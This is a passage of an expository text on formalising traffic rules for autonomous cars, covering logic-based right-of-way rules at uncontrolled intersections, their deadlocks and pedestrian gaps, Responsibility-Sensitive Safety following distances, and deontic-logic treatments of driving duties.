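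Even together, the two formulas do not require *e* to brake in scene C. Once *e* cannot stop, the refined formula places no condition on what it does next, and 50 km/h is within the approach limit of 25 metres. A car that hits the woman at 50 km/h without braking therefore satisfies both formulas, as does one that brakes and hits her at 35 km/h. Requiring the car to brake even when it can't stop would fix this, but it would also forbid the controller of Kapania and colleagues from speeding up to get out of her way.

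## Right of way at an intersection without signs

The pedestrian rule places a duty only on the car. When two cars meet at a crossroads, each could have a duty to the other, so the norm must specify which goes first. In *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*, Karimi and Duggirala (2020) wrote California's rules for this situation in first-order logic. An uncontrolled intersection has no lights, stop signs or yield signs. They took the rules from the state's 2019 driver handbook, turned them into a program and used it to direct traffic in a simulator.

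### Sorting the handbook's sentences

Before writing any logic, Karimi and Duggirala sort the handbook's phrases into definitions, contexts and rules. One definition is that an intersection is any place where two roadways meet. A context limits where a rule applies, and the rule specifies the correct behaviour in that context. A single sentence can contain two of these. In a sentence such as "Drivers at intersections without signs must yield to whoever arrives first", the phrase "at intersections without signs" is the context and the rest is the rule.

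Karimi and Duggirala pick one context, a general uncontrolled intersection, and write only the rules that apply there. Leaving the context out of the formulas keeps them short, but anyone who used them to check driving at traffic lights would wrongly find violations by drivers who had a green light.

Next they rewrite each rule as an "if" sentence about two vehicles. With x for the vehicle that has the duty and y for the other one, the three general rules are

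mustYieldToForRule(x, y, yieldToInside) ↔ (atTheIntersection(x) ∧ inTheIntersection(y))

mustYieldToForRule(x, y, firstInFirstOut) ↔ (atTheIntersection(x) ∧ atTheIntersection(y) ∧ arrivedEarlierThan(y, x))

mustYieldToForRule(x, y, yieldToRight) ↔ (atTheIntersection(x) ∧ atTheIntersection(y) ∧ arrivedSameTime(x, y) ∧ isOnRightOf(y, x))

The double arrow ↔ means "exactly when", so each formula also determines when there is no duty of that kind. A vehicle is *at* the intersection when it has arrived but not entered, and *in* the intersection when it has entered but not left. A vehicle yields to any vehicle in the intersection, then to any that arrived before it, and if two arrived together, to the one on its right.

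The third argument is the name of a rule, so rules are objects in the domain, like cars and lanes. Karimi and Duggirala need these names because drivers do not fulfil all three duties in the same way.

### What a driver does when yielding

The handbook uses "yield" for several different actions. At a yield sign, it means slowing down and being ready to stop. In the passing lane of a motorway, it means moving over to the right. When two cars meet on a steep road too narrow for them to pass, the one facing downhill yields by reversing. A single definition covering all of these would allow a driver at a crossroads to yield by changing lanes. Karimi and Duggirala conclude that each context needs its own formalisation, with its own meaning for the word.

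For uncontrolled intersections, the handbook has no definition at all. They choose stopping and waiting:

mustStopToYield(x) ↔ ∃y (∃L (mustYieldToForRule(x, y, yieldToInside) ∧ requestedLane(x, L) ∧ reservedLane(y, L)) ∨ mustYieldToForRule(x, y, firstInFirstOut) ∨ mustYieldToForRule(x, y, yieldToRight))

A vehicle x waits for another vehicle y to enter first if y arrived first or is on the right. If y is already inside, x must stop only if y is using a lane that x needs. A lane here is a curved path that connects a road into the intersection with a road out of it. A vehicle requests a lane with its turn signal on arrival. Once inside, it reserves the lane it is on and every lane that overlaps it, then releases each overlapping lane after leaving that lane. Two vehicles whose paths don't meet can therefore be inside at the same time.

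All this depends on drivers signalling correctly, as Karimi and Duggirala acknowledge. If a driver turns left without signalling, the formulas treat her as having requested the lane straight ahead. When her car leaves that lane, it no longer reserves anything, even though it is still crossing the path of oncoming traffic. An oncoming car that was waiting for her may then set off.

### Angles, boxes and time steps

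The predicates still contain terms that people understand but that must be defined for a computer, such as "on the right", which the handbook doesn't define. Karimi and Duggirala define it by the angle between two incoming lanes, measured counterclockwise as seen from above. A lane is on the right of another if the angle is more than 30 and less than 150 degrees, and in front of it if the angle is from 150 to 210 degrees. If the angle is within 30 degrees of zero in either direction, the lanes count as the same street.

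More than one road can be on a driver's right by this definition. Where 46th Street, F Street and Pico Way meet in Sacramento, a driver coming from the south has F Street at 50 degrees and Pico Way at 140 degrees, so she yields to cars from both. The lower limit of 30 degrees looks low compared with the minimum of 75 degrees between roads that American design guidance recommends even where space is short, but Pico Way and the north side of 46th Street are only 40 degrees apart.

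A vehicle has "arrived" when it overlaps a box at the end of its lane. The box is 4 metres long in the paper's example, but its length is adjustable and can determine who has the right of way. Suppose one car is 6 metres from the intersection, travelling at 10 km/h, and another is 16 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h. With a 4-metre box, the slow car arrives first, after 0.72 seconds, and the fast car arrives after 0.86 seconds. With a 1-metre box, the fast car arrives first, after 1.08 seconds, and the slow car arrives after 1.8 seconds.

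A short box also leaves a car little room to stop. With the half-second reaction and the braking assumed in the pedestrian case, a car can stop within 4 metres only if it arrives at about 16 km/h or less. A faster car may detect too late that it has to stop. The formulas assume that everybody approaches slowly but don't include this as a requirement.

Two cars arrive "at the same time" if they arrive in the same time step. Karimi and Duggirala divide the clock into steps because people can't perceive very small differences in time, and they leave the length of a step adjustable too. But two cars that arrive a hundredth of a second apart count as first and second if a step boundary falls between them, while two that arrive almost a full step apart can count as simultaneous.

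*Automatic Generation of Test-cases of Increasing Complexity for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (Karimi and Duggirala, 2022) replaced the steps with a threshold, so that two events are simultaneous if they are less than m seconds apart. This is fairer to each pair of cars, but Karimi and Duggirala point out that it isn't transitive. A can be simultaneous with B, and B with C, even when A is clearly earlier than C.

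Putting this threshold into the 2020 formulas can cause a deadlock. Let m be half a second, and suppose car A arrives from the south at 0 seconds, car B from the east at 0.4 and car C from the north at 0.8. A and B count as simultaneous and B is on A's right, so A waits for B. B waits for C for the same reason. C arrived more than half a second after A, so C waits for A, and no car can go. The cruder definition, which divides time into half-second steps starting at zero, avoids this deadlock. A and B share a step and C arrives in a later one, so B goes first.

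### Why a T-intersection needs its own rules

At a T-intersection, one road ends at another that continues. Vehicles on the continuing road, the through road, have priority:

mustYieldToForRule(x, y, throughRoadFirst) ↔ (atTheIntersection(x) ∧ vehicleOnThroughRoad(y) ∧ ¬vehicleOnThroughRoad(x))

Karimi and Duggirala count a lane into the intersection as part of the through road if a driver in it can leave the intersection without using a turn signal. This works because anyone coming from the road that ends has to turn.

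This rule conflicts with the rule about yielding to the right. Suppose car *a* is on the through road, car *b* comes from the road that ends, on *a*'s right, and they arrive together. Then *a* must stop for *b* under yieldToRight, and *b* must stop for *a* under throughRoadFirst, so neither car could proceed with both rules in force. Karimi and Duggirala hold that a rule for a special type of intersection overrides one for all intersections. They implement this by treating the T-intersection as a separate context with its own list of rules. The chapter on the Highway Code covers ways of writing an exception into the formula.

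The new meaning of "on the through road" also needs a distance limit, since a car a kilometre away shouldn't hold anybody up. The handbook's advice on entering traffic suggests a gap of about half a block in a city and a full block on a highway. Karimi and Duggirala reuse the arrival box for this, which would have to be much longer than 4 metres here, because a car at 50 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.3 seconds and would give a driver on the side road too little warning.

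In one simulation, a car on the side road waits for a car on the through road, then for another that arrives in the meantime, and proceeds only when the through road is clear. On a busy road, it could wait for hours. California's Vehicle Code addresses this problem in the similar case of a side road with a stop sign. Once a driver has yielded, she may proceed, and the other approaching vehicles must yield to her. The 2022 paper lists this provision among its rules.

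### Running the rules as a program

Karimi and Duggirala use Herbrand semantics, in which the domain consists of exactly the names that occur in the rules and the facts. If the facts mention three cars, twelve lanes and nine moments, "for some time T" means "for one of those nine moments". In the standard semantics used for the street scene at the start, the domain can also contain objects that have no name.

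The rules also contain no function symbols. A function such as next(t) would produce infinitely many names, next(t), next(next(t)) and so on, and make the domain infinite. Without functions, both are finite, so a computer can try every name in place of every variable.

The assumption that every object has a name is harmless in a simulator, which creates all the cars and can name each one. On a real road, a cyclist whom the sensors missed has no name, so the formulas do not cover her and the car can satisfy all of them while driving into her. Herbrand semantics also treats different names as different objects, so a lorry that the tracking software has recorded twice counts as two lorries.

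Finite domains suit answer set programming, in which a solver computes what follows from a list of facts and rules. Karimi and Duggirala used a system called Clingo. Their rule for yielding to those inside is, in Clingo,

`mustYieldToForRule(V1, V2, yieldToInside) :- atTheIntersection(V1), inTheIntersection(V2).`

The part before `:-` is true if everything after it is true. This gives one direction of the double arrow in the formula. The other direction holds because an answer set contains only what the facts and rules support, and anything not in it counts as false. "Not entered" likewise means nothing shows that the car has entered. An "or" becomes several rules with the same conclusion, so mustStopToYield needs three. The rules for uncontrolled intersections take up about 150 lines.

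Suppose car *a* comes from the south and car *b* from the east, and both want to go straight on.

| Time step | New fact | Must *a* stop? | Must *b* stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | *a* and *b* arrive | yes, *b* is on its right | no |
| 14 | *b* enters | yes, *b* has reserved a lane that *a* needs | no |
| 17 | *b* leaves *a*'s lane | no | no |

At step 17, an additional fact removes a conclusion, which never happens in classical first-order logic. A traffic controller must be able to remove conclusions this way because the duty to wait has to end at some point.

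### The simulation

Karimi and Duggirala connected the program to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA's game engine detects when a vehicle touches a box or a lane, and each event becomes a fact. The solver runs only when a new event occurs. The program deletes a vehicle's events when the vehicle leaves the intersection, which keeps the list of facts short. With 120 cars, trucks and motorcycles on the map, the simulator ran at about 40 frames per second on a laptop. This is good evidence that the rules take little compute to evaluate, at least when the positions of all vehicles are already known.

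The simulation in CARLA is only weak evidence that the rules are right. By default, CARLA's vehicles cross an uncontrolled intersection one at a time. Karimi and Duggirala report that traffic under their rules looks more realistic and gets through faster, but they judged the traffic by watching it and give no figure for throughput. They acknowledge that they still need to test for false positives, where the formulas require a stop that the handbook was not meant to require, and false negatives, where the formulas omit a stop that it was meant to require. Somebody must decide what the handbook means before these errors can be counted, and Karimi and Duggirala suggest legislators, lawyers, police and traffic engineers.

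The formulas give a false negative when two cars face each other across the intersection, arrive in the same time step, and one is about to turn left across the other's path. Neither car is already inside, neither came first, and neither is on the other's right, so neither has to stop and both may enter at once. In the simulator, a basic collision-avoidance system might prevent a crash, but the formulas do not. The 2022 paper includes the missing rule, from the Vehicle Code, that a driver who turns left yields to oncoming traffic.

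In that paper, Karimi and Duggirala use the rules both to direct traffic and to judge a driver they do not control, in scenes that become harder as they add cars. CARLA's own autopilot had to turn left at a four-way stop. It passed with one other car and failed with two. With an added safety layer, Intel's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, it passed with two and failed with three. Every scene came with a recorded way of passing it, so the autopilot did not fail because a scene was impossible.

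### Four cars at once

Now let one car arrive from each direction in the same time step. At an ordinary crossroads, each has another on its right:

- the car from the south waits for the car from the east
- the car from the east waits for the car from the north
- the car from the north waits for the car from the west
- the car from the west waits for the car from the south

All four vehicles must stop. Each waits for another to enter the intersection, but none is permitted to. The arrival times are fixed and no new event occurs, so the solver returns the same answer however long the vehicles wait.

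The rules Karimi and Duggirala publish do not break the tie, and none of the simulated situations they describe has cars arriving from all four directions at once. In one of their examples, the crossing of Harrison Street and Providence Street in Worcester, Massachusetts, they list which incoming lane is to the right of which, and the list forms a complete circle.

The test for violations doesn't detect the standstill either. A vehicle breaks the rules if it must stop at one time step and has entered the intersection at the next. Four cars that never move therefore break no rule, while the first one to enter does. As with the car that never leaves its garage, one can add a requirement of progress. If the requirement is "every car eventually enters", no behaviour can satisfy it without a violation. A computer can find this contradiction, but adding the requirement doesn't resolve the standstill.

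The problem comes from writing right of way as a relation between two vehicles. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) use similar rules for pairs of cars and note that the resulting relation is not transitive, giving the example of four cars that arrive at the same time. Karimi and Duggirala (2022) observe that each right-of-way rule concerns two vehicles and ignores all others. Another car therefore can't resolve the problem, because its arrival can add duties but can't cancel any.

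Some of these standstills are unnecessary. If all four drivers want to turn right, their paths never meet and they could all go at once. The formulas still require them to wait, because the rule about yielding to the right has no condition about lanes. Adding the lane condition that already applies to vehicles inside the intersection would let them go, but it would not help four drivers who all want to go straight.

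The angles between the roads also affect whether the cars form a circle in which each has another on its right. At the Sacramento intersection, a car from the north side of 46th Street has no car on its right under the 30-to-150-degree definition. If four cars arrive at the same time, it goes first, followed by the cars from Pico Way, F Street and the south, in that order. But three cars can form a circle where three roads meet at 120 degrees.

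It is tempting to look for the answer in the law. As reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21800*, the rule applies when "two vehicles" enter from different highways at the same time, and the one on the left yields to the one on its immediate right. "Two vehicles" is ambiguous. It can mean any two vehicles:

∀x ∀y ((SameTime(x, y) ∧ OnRight(y, x)) → YieldsTo(x, y))

Or it can mean two vehicles and no others:

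∀x ∀y ((SameTime(x, y) ∧ OnRight(y, x) ∧ ∀z (SameTime(z, x) → (z = x ∨ z = y))) → YieldsTo(x, y))

Under the first reading, four cars deadlock. Under the second, the rule doesn't apply to four cars, so nobody has to yield and all four may enter. The second reading also fails with three cars at a crossroads. The first handles that case well, because one of the three has nobody on its right and can go. The first reading is better, but it needs a rule for breaking ties.

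Answer set programming has a convenient tool for this. A choice rule makes the solver pick a given number of items from a list:

`{ mayGo(V) : atTheIntersection(V) } = 1 :- standstill.`

If *standstill* means that no car is inside the intersection and every car at it must stop, this rule selects exactly one car to go, and mustStopToYield then needs an exception for that car. The rule would work in Karimi and Duggirala's simulation, where one program computes the right of way for the whole intersection, but not if each car ran its own copy of the program, because two copies could select different cars.

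Cars that can't settle which of them goes first can break the deadlock at random. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) lets a stuck car accelerate with a probability of 0.25, citing a result about concurrent systems that deterministic choices alone cannot prevent such deadlocks. If four stuck cars draw independently, exactly one starts in 42% of rounds, none in 32%, and two or more in 26%, so the cars still need a way to avoid each other. In *A-DRIVE* (2022), connected vehicles that wait for each other before the stop line also use random numbers to break the tie.

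The impossibility result applies only to cars in exactly the same situation that follow exactly the same rule. At a real crossroads, compass directions distinguish the cars, so the rule "the northernmost car goes first" would break every tie without randomness. But no human driver knows that rule, and an autonomous car that relied on it would be waiting for people who were waiting for it. In mixed traffic, it seems best to creep forward slowly after a pause and stop again if somebody else moves, which is roughly what people do, although this violates the formulas as written.

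### The missing pedestrian

As long as drivers agree, it hardly matters morally which of them goes first. The handbook's rule about those already inside the intersection matters more, because it covers "traffic and pedestrians". Karimi and Duggirala quote that rule, but before writing any formulas they replace "traffic and pedestrians" with "vehicle V2", which leaves pedestrians out.

The formula doesn't restrict y to vehicles, so y can be a pedestrian. Suppose a woman *p* is walking across the intersection while the ego vehicle *e* waits to enter. inTheIntersection(p) is false, because under the rules the only way to enter is from an incoming traffic lane, and she came from the pavement. If someone adds by hand the fact that she is in the intersection, *e* must yield to her, but it only has to stop if she has reserved a lane. She can't reserve one without requesting it, which requires a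 turn signal. The solver can't derive that she has reserved a lane, so it treats that as false, and *e* can enter and hit her without violating any rule.

This omission is common in work of this kind. All the moving objects in the 2022 test scenes are cars, and *Traffic Scenario Logic* (Wang, Xu and Ji, 2024), which also uses a solver based on answer set programming, covers only traffic without pedestrians. The reason is that lanes limit a car to a few possible paths, while pedestrians can move more freely.

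Translating the current handbook literally would create another deadlock, this one with two participants. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* now includes the sentence "Pedestrians always have the right-of-way," but it also has pedestrians wait for a vehicle that arrived first. If vehicle *e* arrives just before pedestrian *p*, each must wait for the other. An ethical norm should require *e* to wait.

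Three additional predicates are enough to restore the duty:

- Pedestrian(p), which could follow the DMV's list: people who walk, people on skates or skateboards, and people with disabilities who use a wheelchair or tricycle.
- On(p, c), which means that p is now on c, a strip of road that somebody is using to cross. It needs no paint, because under the handbook pedestrians have priority in unmarked crosswalks too.
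- Crosses(c, L), which means that the strip c cuts across the path of a vehicle using lane L, including the stretches just before and just after the intersection, where crosswalks usually are.

The new duty is then

mustYieldToForRule(x, p, yieldToPedestrian) ↔ (atTheIntersection(x) ∧ Pedestrian(p) ∧ ∃c On(p, c))

and mustStopToYield(x) gets a fourth alternative:

∃p ∃c ∃L (mustYieldToForRule(x, p, yieldToPedestrian) ∧ On(p, c) ∧ requestedLane(x, L) ∧ Crosses(c, L))

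Adding pedestrians takes two more rules in Clingo. Under these rules, a car about to turn right waits for a pedestrian on the crosswalk around the corner, while a car going straight does not. The turning car waits until the pedestrian has left the crosswalk, which fits California's rule that the duty covers the whole crosswalk. Because pedestrians have no duty to wait for cars in these formulas, adding them cannot create another circular wait like the one with four cars.

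The rules so far do not protect people at the kerb. The handbook says that a pedestrian who makes eye contact with the driver is ready to cross, and that the driver should yield. A car with nobody in the driver's seat needs another way to tell that a pedestrian is ready to cross.

This system also assigns duties only to vehicles that have arrived at the intersection but not yet entered it. If the pedestrian steps onto the far crosswalk when *e* is halfway through its turn, *e* has no duty under this system to stop for her. The refined pedestrian formula applies wherever the car is, so it covers this case if *e* can still stop.

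## Keeping a safe distance, and what "ought" adds

Right of way settles who goes first where paths cross. For most of a drive, though, a car is simply following another one, and the norm is to leave enough room to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the safety layer that helped CARLA's autopilot cope with one more car in the previous case, turns this norm into arithmetic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at Intel's Mobileye division in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and formalise five rules of common sense:

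1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you.
4. Take care where you can't see far, because a pedestrian or a car may be hidden from view.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

The promise of RSS is that the car will never cause an accident, not that it will never be in one, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop other cars from swerving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to prove this because test drives can't show it. By their estimate, it would take about 30 billion miles to demonstrate a rate of one death per billion hours, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

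Rule 4 is weaker than it looks, because how much care it requires depends on a number it doesn't specify. A car that prepared for the worst in every hidden spot could hardly move, so RSS lets it ignore "unreasonable" situations, such as a hidden road user who moves faster than some limit. The limit depends on the place and on who has priority. In the example of a child hidden behind a parked car, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the car may assume that no hidden pedestrian will jump into the road. That assumption is risky outside a school, where a regulator could set a stricter limit and force the car to slow down.

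### The distance, term by term

Let the ego vehicle *e* follow a car *f* in the same lane. In the worst case that RSS considers, *f* suddenly brakes hard, while *e* accelerates during its response time and then brakes only as hard as it must. Suppose both cars travel at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, *e* accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared and then brakes at 4 or more, and *f* brakes at 8 or less.

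- During the response time, *e* covers 14 × 0.5 = 7 metres at its present speed.
- Accelerating adds ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 metres and brings *e* up to 15 metres per second.
- Braking from that speed takes 15² / (2 × 4) = 28.125 metres.
- Meanwhile *f* travels 14² / (2 × 8) = 12.25 metres before it stops, and *e* can use that room too.

The minimum distance is 7 + 0.25 + 28.125 − 12.25, or about 23 metres. In general, with v and w for the speeds of *e* and *f*, ρ for the response time, a for the acceleration, and β_e and β_f for the two braking rates, it is

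d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2β_e − w² / 2β_f

or zero if the result is negative. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because *f* brakes harder than *e*. Once the two speeds are equal, *f* is the slower car from then on, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

The result depends heavily on the assumed braking:

| *e* brakes at least at (m/s²) | *f* brakes at most at (m/s²) | Minimum distance |
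|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 23.1 m |
| 4 | 6 | 19.0 m |
| 4 | 10 | 25.6 m |
| 4 | no limit | 35.4 m |
| 3 | 8 | 32.5 m |
| 6 | 8 | 13.8 m |
| 8 | 8 | 9.1 m |

If there were no limit on how hard *f* could brake, *e* would have to treat every moving car in front as already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to choose the values.

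The choice also determines who is to blame. Suppose *e* stays 23.1 metres behind *f*, and *f* brakes at 10 m/s² because a child has run into the road. In the worst case, that distance is 2.5 metres too short, and *e* hits *f* at about 16 km/h. Under RSS, *f* is responsible because it braked harder than the limit of 8 m/s², though few people would blame a driver for braking that hard to save a child.

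### From "always far enough" to "brake when too close"

As a first-order formula with real arithmetic, the rule for these values is

∀y ∀t ((Vehicle(y) ∧ SameLane(e, y, t) ∧ Ahead(y, e, t)) → gap(e, y, t) ≥ 0.5·speed(e, t) + 0.25 + (speed(e, t) + 1)²/8 − speed(y, t)²/16)

The domain now includes real numbers, and gap and speed are functions that return them.

This property is stricter than RSS. If *e* is exactly 23.1 metres behind *f* and *f* starts to brake, the gap shrinks while the required distance grows, so *e* violates the formula before it could possibly react. RSS calls such a situation dangerous and requires a "proper response" to it. For the first half second, *e* may do anything except accelerate by more than 2 metres per second squared. After that, it must brake at 4 or more until the gap is safe again, and if it comes to a halt first, it must stay there. Let TooClose(e, y, t)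 mean that y is ahead of *e* in its lane and the gap is below the minimum. The duty to brake is then

∀y ∀t (∀u (t − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ t → TooClose(e, y, u)) → (acceleration(e, t) ≤ −4 ∨ speed(e, t) = 0))

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for following distances in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The paper also describes how to compile such models into Python code for simulations. If a model has a safety proof, the proof carries over to the code. If the model is unverified, a counterexample found by testing the code is also a counterexample to the model.

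### First the form, then the numbers

The safe-distance formula combines the choice of when the duty applies with the choice of how many metres it requires. Rizaldi and colleagues separated these choices in 2017, when they formalised German overtaking rules in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll describe and adopt the method in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020).

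The first step, codification, fixes the logical form and leaves the predicates abstract:

∀y ∀t ((SameLane(e, y, t) ∧ Ahead(y, e, t)) → SafeDistance(e, y, t))

The second step, concretisation, gives each predicate a definition that a computer can evaluate. Ahead(y, e, t) could mean that the rear bumper of y is further along the lane than the front bumper of e, and SafeDistance(e, y, t) could mean that the gap is at least d. Separating the steps lets a lawyer object to the first formula without knowing any physics, and lets an engineer change the braking rates without rewriting that formula. Rizaldi and colleagues also used a theorem prover to show that their definition of a safe distance was correct.

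The German rule leaves open details that the second step has to settle. As Esterle and colleagues translate it, a driver must be able to pull up safely even if the vehicle in front "suddenly slows down or stops". If stopping suddenly means braking to a halt, *e* needs 23 metres in the example. If it includes stopping dead, as when *f* hits a wall, *e* needs 35. Esterle and colleagues add that the strongest possible braking isn't clearly defined either and changes with the road surface.

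Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues went through both steps for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They added an exception for a car that cuts in and takes away the gap, which gives *e* three seconds to restore it. Translated from temporal logic, the rule is

∀y ∀t ((SameLane(e, y, t) ∧ Ahead(y, e, t) ∧ ¬∃s (t − 3 ≤ s ≤ t ∧ StartsCutIn(y, e, s))) → SafeDistance(e, y, t))

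To calculate the distance, they assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, no acceleration before braking, and braking at 10 metres per second squared for *e* and 10.5 for the car in front. At 14 metres per second this gives 4.7 metres, a fifth of the distance in the example above, although the logical form is nearly the same.

They then checked more than 2,500 vehicles recorded on real roads, and only 62.92% complied. Their values require a following distance of just 11 metres when both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, so the drivers who didn't comply were either extremely close or closing in fast. These recordings would refute the formula if it described how people drive, but they don't refute it as a norm, because people ought to keep their distance whether or not they do.

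### Duties that begin with a violation

The formula for the safe distance has no symbol for "ought". It states that *e* keeps its distance, and anyone who uses it as a norm adds the "ought" themselves. Reading "always" as "ought" doesn't put it into the logic, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) explain in *Algorithmic Ethics*. In temporal logic, "always p" implies p, so if "always" meant "ought", a car would do whatever it ought to do. Saying that a car ought to keep its distance but doesn't would then be a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the car should now accelerate.

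Deontic logic has an operator O for "it ought to be that". In the standard version, O p means that p is true in every ideal world (a world where everybody does what they should). The real world may not be ideal, so O p and ¬p can both be true.

The standard version has trouble with duties that arise only when somebody breaks another duty, and the RSS duty to brake is close to one of these. Roderick Chisholm published the classic puzzle in 1963. In a driving version, let K mean that *e* keeps its distance and B that it brakes hard:

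1. *e* ought to keep its distance: O K.
2. It ought to be that if *e* keeps its distance, it doesn't brake hard, which would endanger the car behind: O(K → ¬B).
3. If *e* doesn't keep its distance, it ought to brake hard: ¬K → O B.
4. *e* doesn't keep its distance: ¬K.

These sentences are consistent in English. But the first two imply O ¬B, because *e* keeps its distance in every ideal world and therefore doesn't brake hard in any of them. The last two imply O B. O B and O ¬B can't both hold in standard deontic logic, because no ideal world could contain both B and ¬B.

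Moving the operator to the front of the third sentence, giving O(¬K → B), removes the contradiction but makes the sentence worthless. ¬K is false in every ideal world, so the conditional is true there whatever follows the arrow. For the same reason, "It ought to be that if *e* is too close, it accelerates" is also true.

### Dominance Act Utilitarianism

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a different deontic logic, Dominance Act Utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Horty developed. It derives duties from the values of possible futures.

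Time in this logic is a tree. Each point where it can branch is a moment, and each complete path through the tree is a history, one way in which everything could go. When an agent acts, some histories become impossible, so the logic identifies an action with the set of histories that remain possible after it. Every history has a numerical value. Suppose *e* can keep its distance or follow closely, and *f* can keep its speed or brake hard:

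| | *f* keeps its speed | *f* brakes hard |
|---|---|---|
| *e* keeps its distance | 10 | 8 |
| *e* follows closely | 10 | 0 |

One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. Keeping the distance dominates following closely, because it is equally good in the first column and better in the second. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, so keeping the distance is the only optimal action here.

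The obligation operator is ⊙. The formula ⊙[e cstit: A] means that *e* ought to see to it that A, where "cstit" stands for "sees to it that", with a c for the logician Brian Chellas. It is true at a moment m exactly when

K ⊆ |A|ₘ for every optimal action K

where K is now an action and |A|ₘ is the set of histories through m in which A is true. In words, every optimal action guarantees A. In the table, *e* ought to see to it that it keeps its distance. Nothing in the definition depends on which action *e* takes, so the duty is still true at that moment if *e* follows closely.

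In an earlier paper, *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show how violating one duty can lead to another. A car is behind a slower one and can stay in its lane or pull out into oncoming traffic. Every history in which it stays has a higher value than any in which it pulls out, so it ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, it reaches a new moment with new options. Remaining in the wrong lane now leads to a collision, so it ought to change lanes within two time steps. The two duties don't contradict each other because they belong to different moments.

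Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider it an advantage that the second duty follows automatically, whereas in temporal logic a designer would have to write a rule for it. But someone still has to assign values to the histories, including those that begin with a mistake, and the duties can be very sensitive to these numbers. Suppose the table's value for following closely while *f* keeps its speed were 11 instead of 10, because the passengers arrive slightly earlier. Neither action would then dominate the other, since each is better in one column. Both would be optimal, and *e* would no longer have a duty to keep its distance. Dominance ignores how likely each column is and how much is at stake in it, so a small gain in time can cancel the duty to avoid a disaster.

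The definition also produces some odd duties. Whatever the optimal actions guarantee becomes obligatory, even if it had no effect on the values. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a constraint on the motor's energy consumption. An unfulfilled duty also doesn't always carry over to the next moment. Suppose *e* ought to restore the gap now or in the next second, and doesn't do it now. They show that *e* doesn't always have a duty to restore it in the next second, but does if restoring the gap is still part of every optimal action.

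### What follows from the RSS rules

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated the first three RSS rules into this logic and left out the fourth and fifth, including the one about limited visibility, as too vague. They added a sixth rule, based on the RSS paper's discussion of overcautious driving, that a car need not wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes.

The rule about right of way led to the first undesirable result. A car takes the right of way if it proceeds although not everybody has given way to it. The duty not to do this is a duty to see to it that

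¬Proceeds(e) ∨ EverybodyGivesWay(e)

Now *e* skids on a wet road and slides into the junction. The derivation has four steps:

1. Since the duty holds, every optimal action guarantees ¬Proceeds(e) ∨ EverybodyGivesWay(e).
2. The car is sliding, so ¬Proceeds(e) is false in every history that is still possible.
3. Every optimal action therefore guarantees EverybodyGivesWay(e).
4. By the definition of ⊙, *e* ought to see to it that everybody gives way.

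A skidding car would have a duty to control all the other drivers. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace the rule with a duty to see to it that *e* does not proceed unless it has the right of way. That condition, Granted(e) ∨ ¬Proceeds(e), has the same logical form, so the same four steps give the skidding car a duty to see to it that others grant it the right of way. The real mistake is in step 1, which insists that the duty still holds during the skid. If no action of *e* can make the others give way, the duty lapses by the definition of ⊙.

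A duty not to hit the car in front lapses in the same way once a collision is unavoidable. The pedestrian formula needed the extra predicate CanStopBefore to make the duty lapse, but here the lapse follows from the definition. A driver who made the collision unavoidable by following too closely still broke a duty earlier, when keeping a safe distance was possible.

The second result concerns accidents between other cars. Under RSS, *e* works out its proper response to each other car separately and follows the strictest. This calculation doesn't account for crashes between two other cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a car can help cause such a crash, for example by braking repeatedly until the car behind brakes too and is hit by a third car.

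Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a second operator, "deliberately sees to it that", which means that *e* guarantees something that was not inevitable. Suppose that some of the actions open to *e* guarantee φ, a crash between two other cars, and others don't. *e* refrains from causing φ if it chooses an action that doesn't guarantee φ. It refrains from refraining if it chooses one that does, which is the same as deliberately causing φ. They interpret RSS as permitting a car to refrain from refraining, so in their formalisation RSS permits the car to facilitate accidents.

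The logic is sound, but the argument covers fewer cases than the example suggests. Braking repeatedly doesn't guarantee a crash, because the third driver may be paying attention, so by the definition *e* has not seen to it that the crash happens. RSS would also hold the third driver responsible for following too closely. The RSS paper contains a case that is better evidence for the objection. In it, a car swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the car behind, which could not see the stationary vehicle, crashes into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues find that the car that crashed is not responsible, and they are unsure whether one can blame the car that swerved, because it was not in the accident.

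### What the model checker verified

To find out which duties a controller has, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas model it as a network of states and actions, with a weight on every transition. For example, the weight could be the time left before a collision, and the value of a history could be the shortest such time along it. Their algorithm computes the best and worst values that can follow each action available at the start. It discards any action whose best value is lower than another action's worst, then uses an ordinary model checker to test whether all the remaining actions guarantee A.

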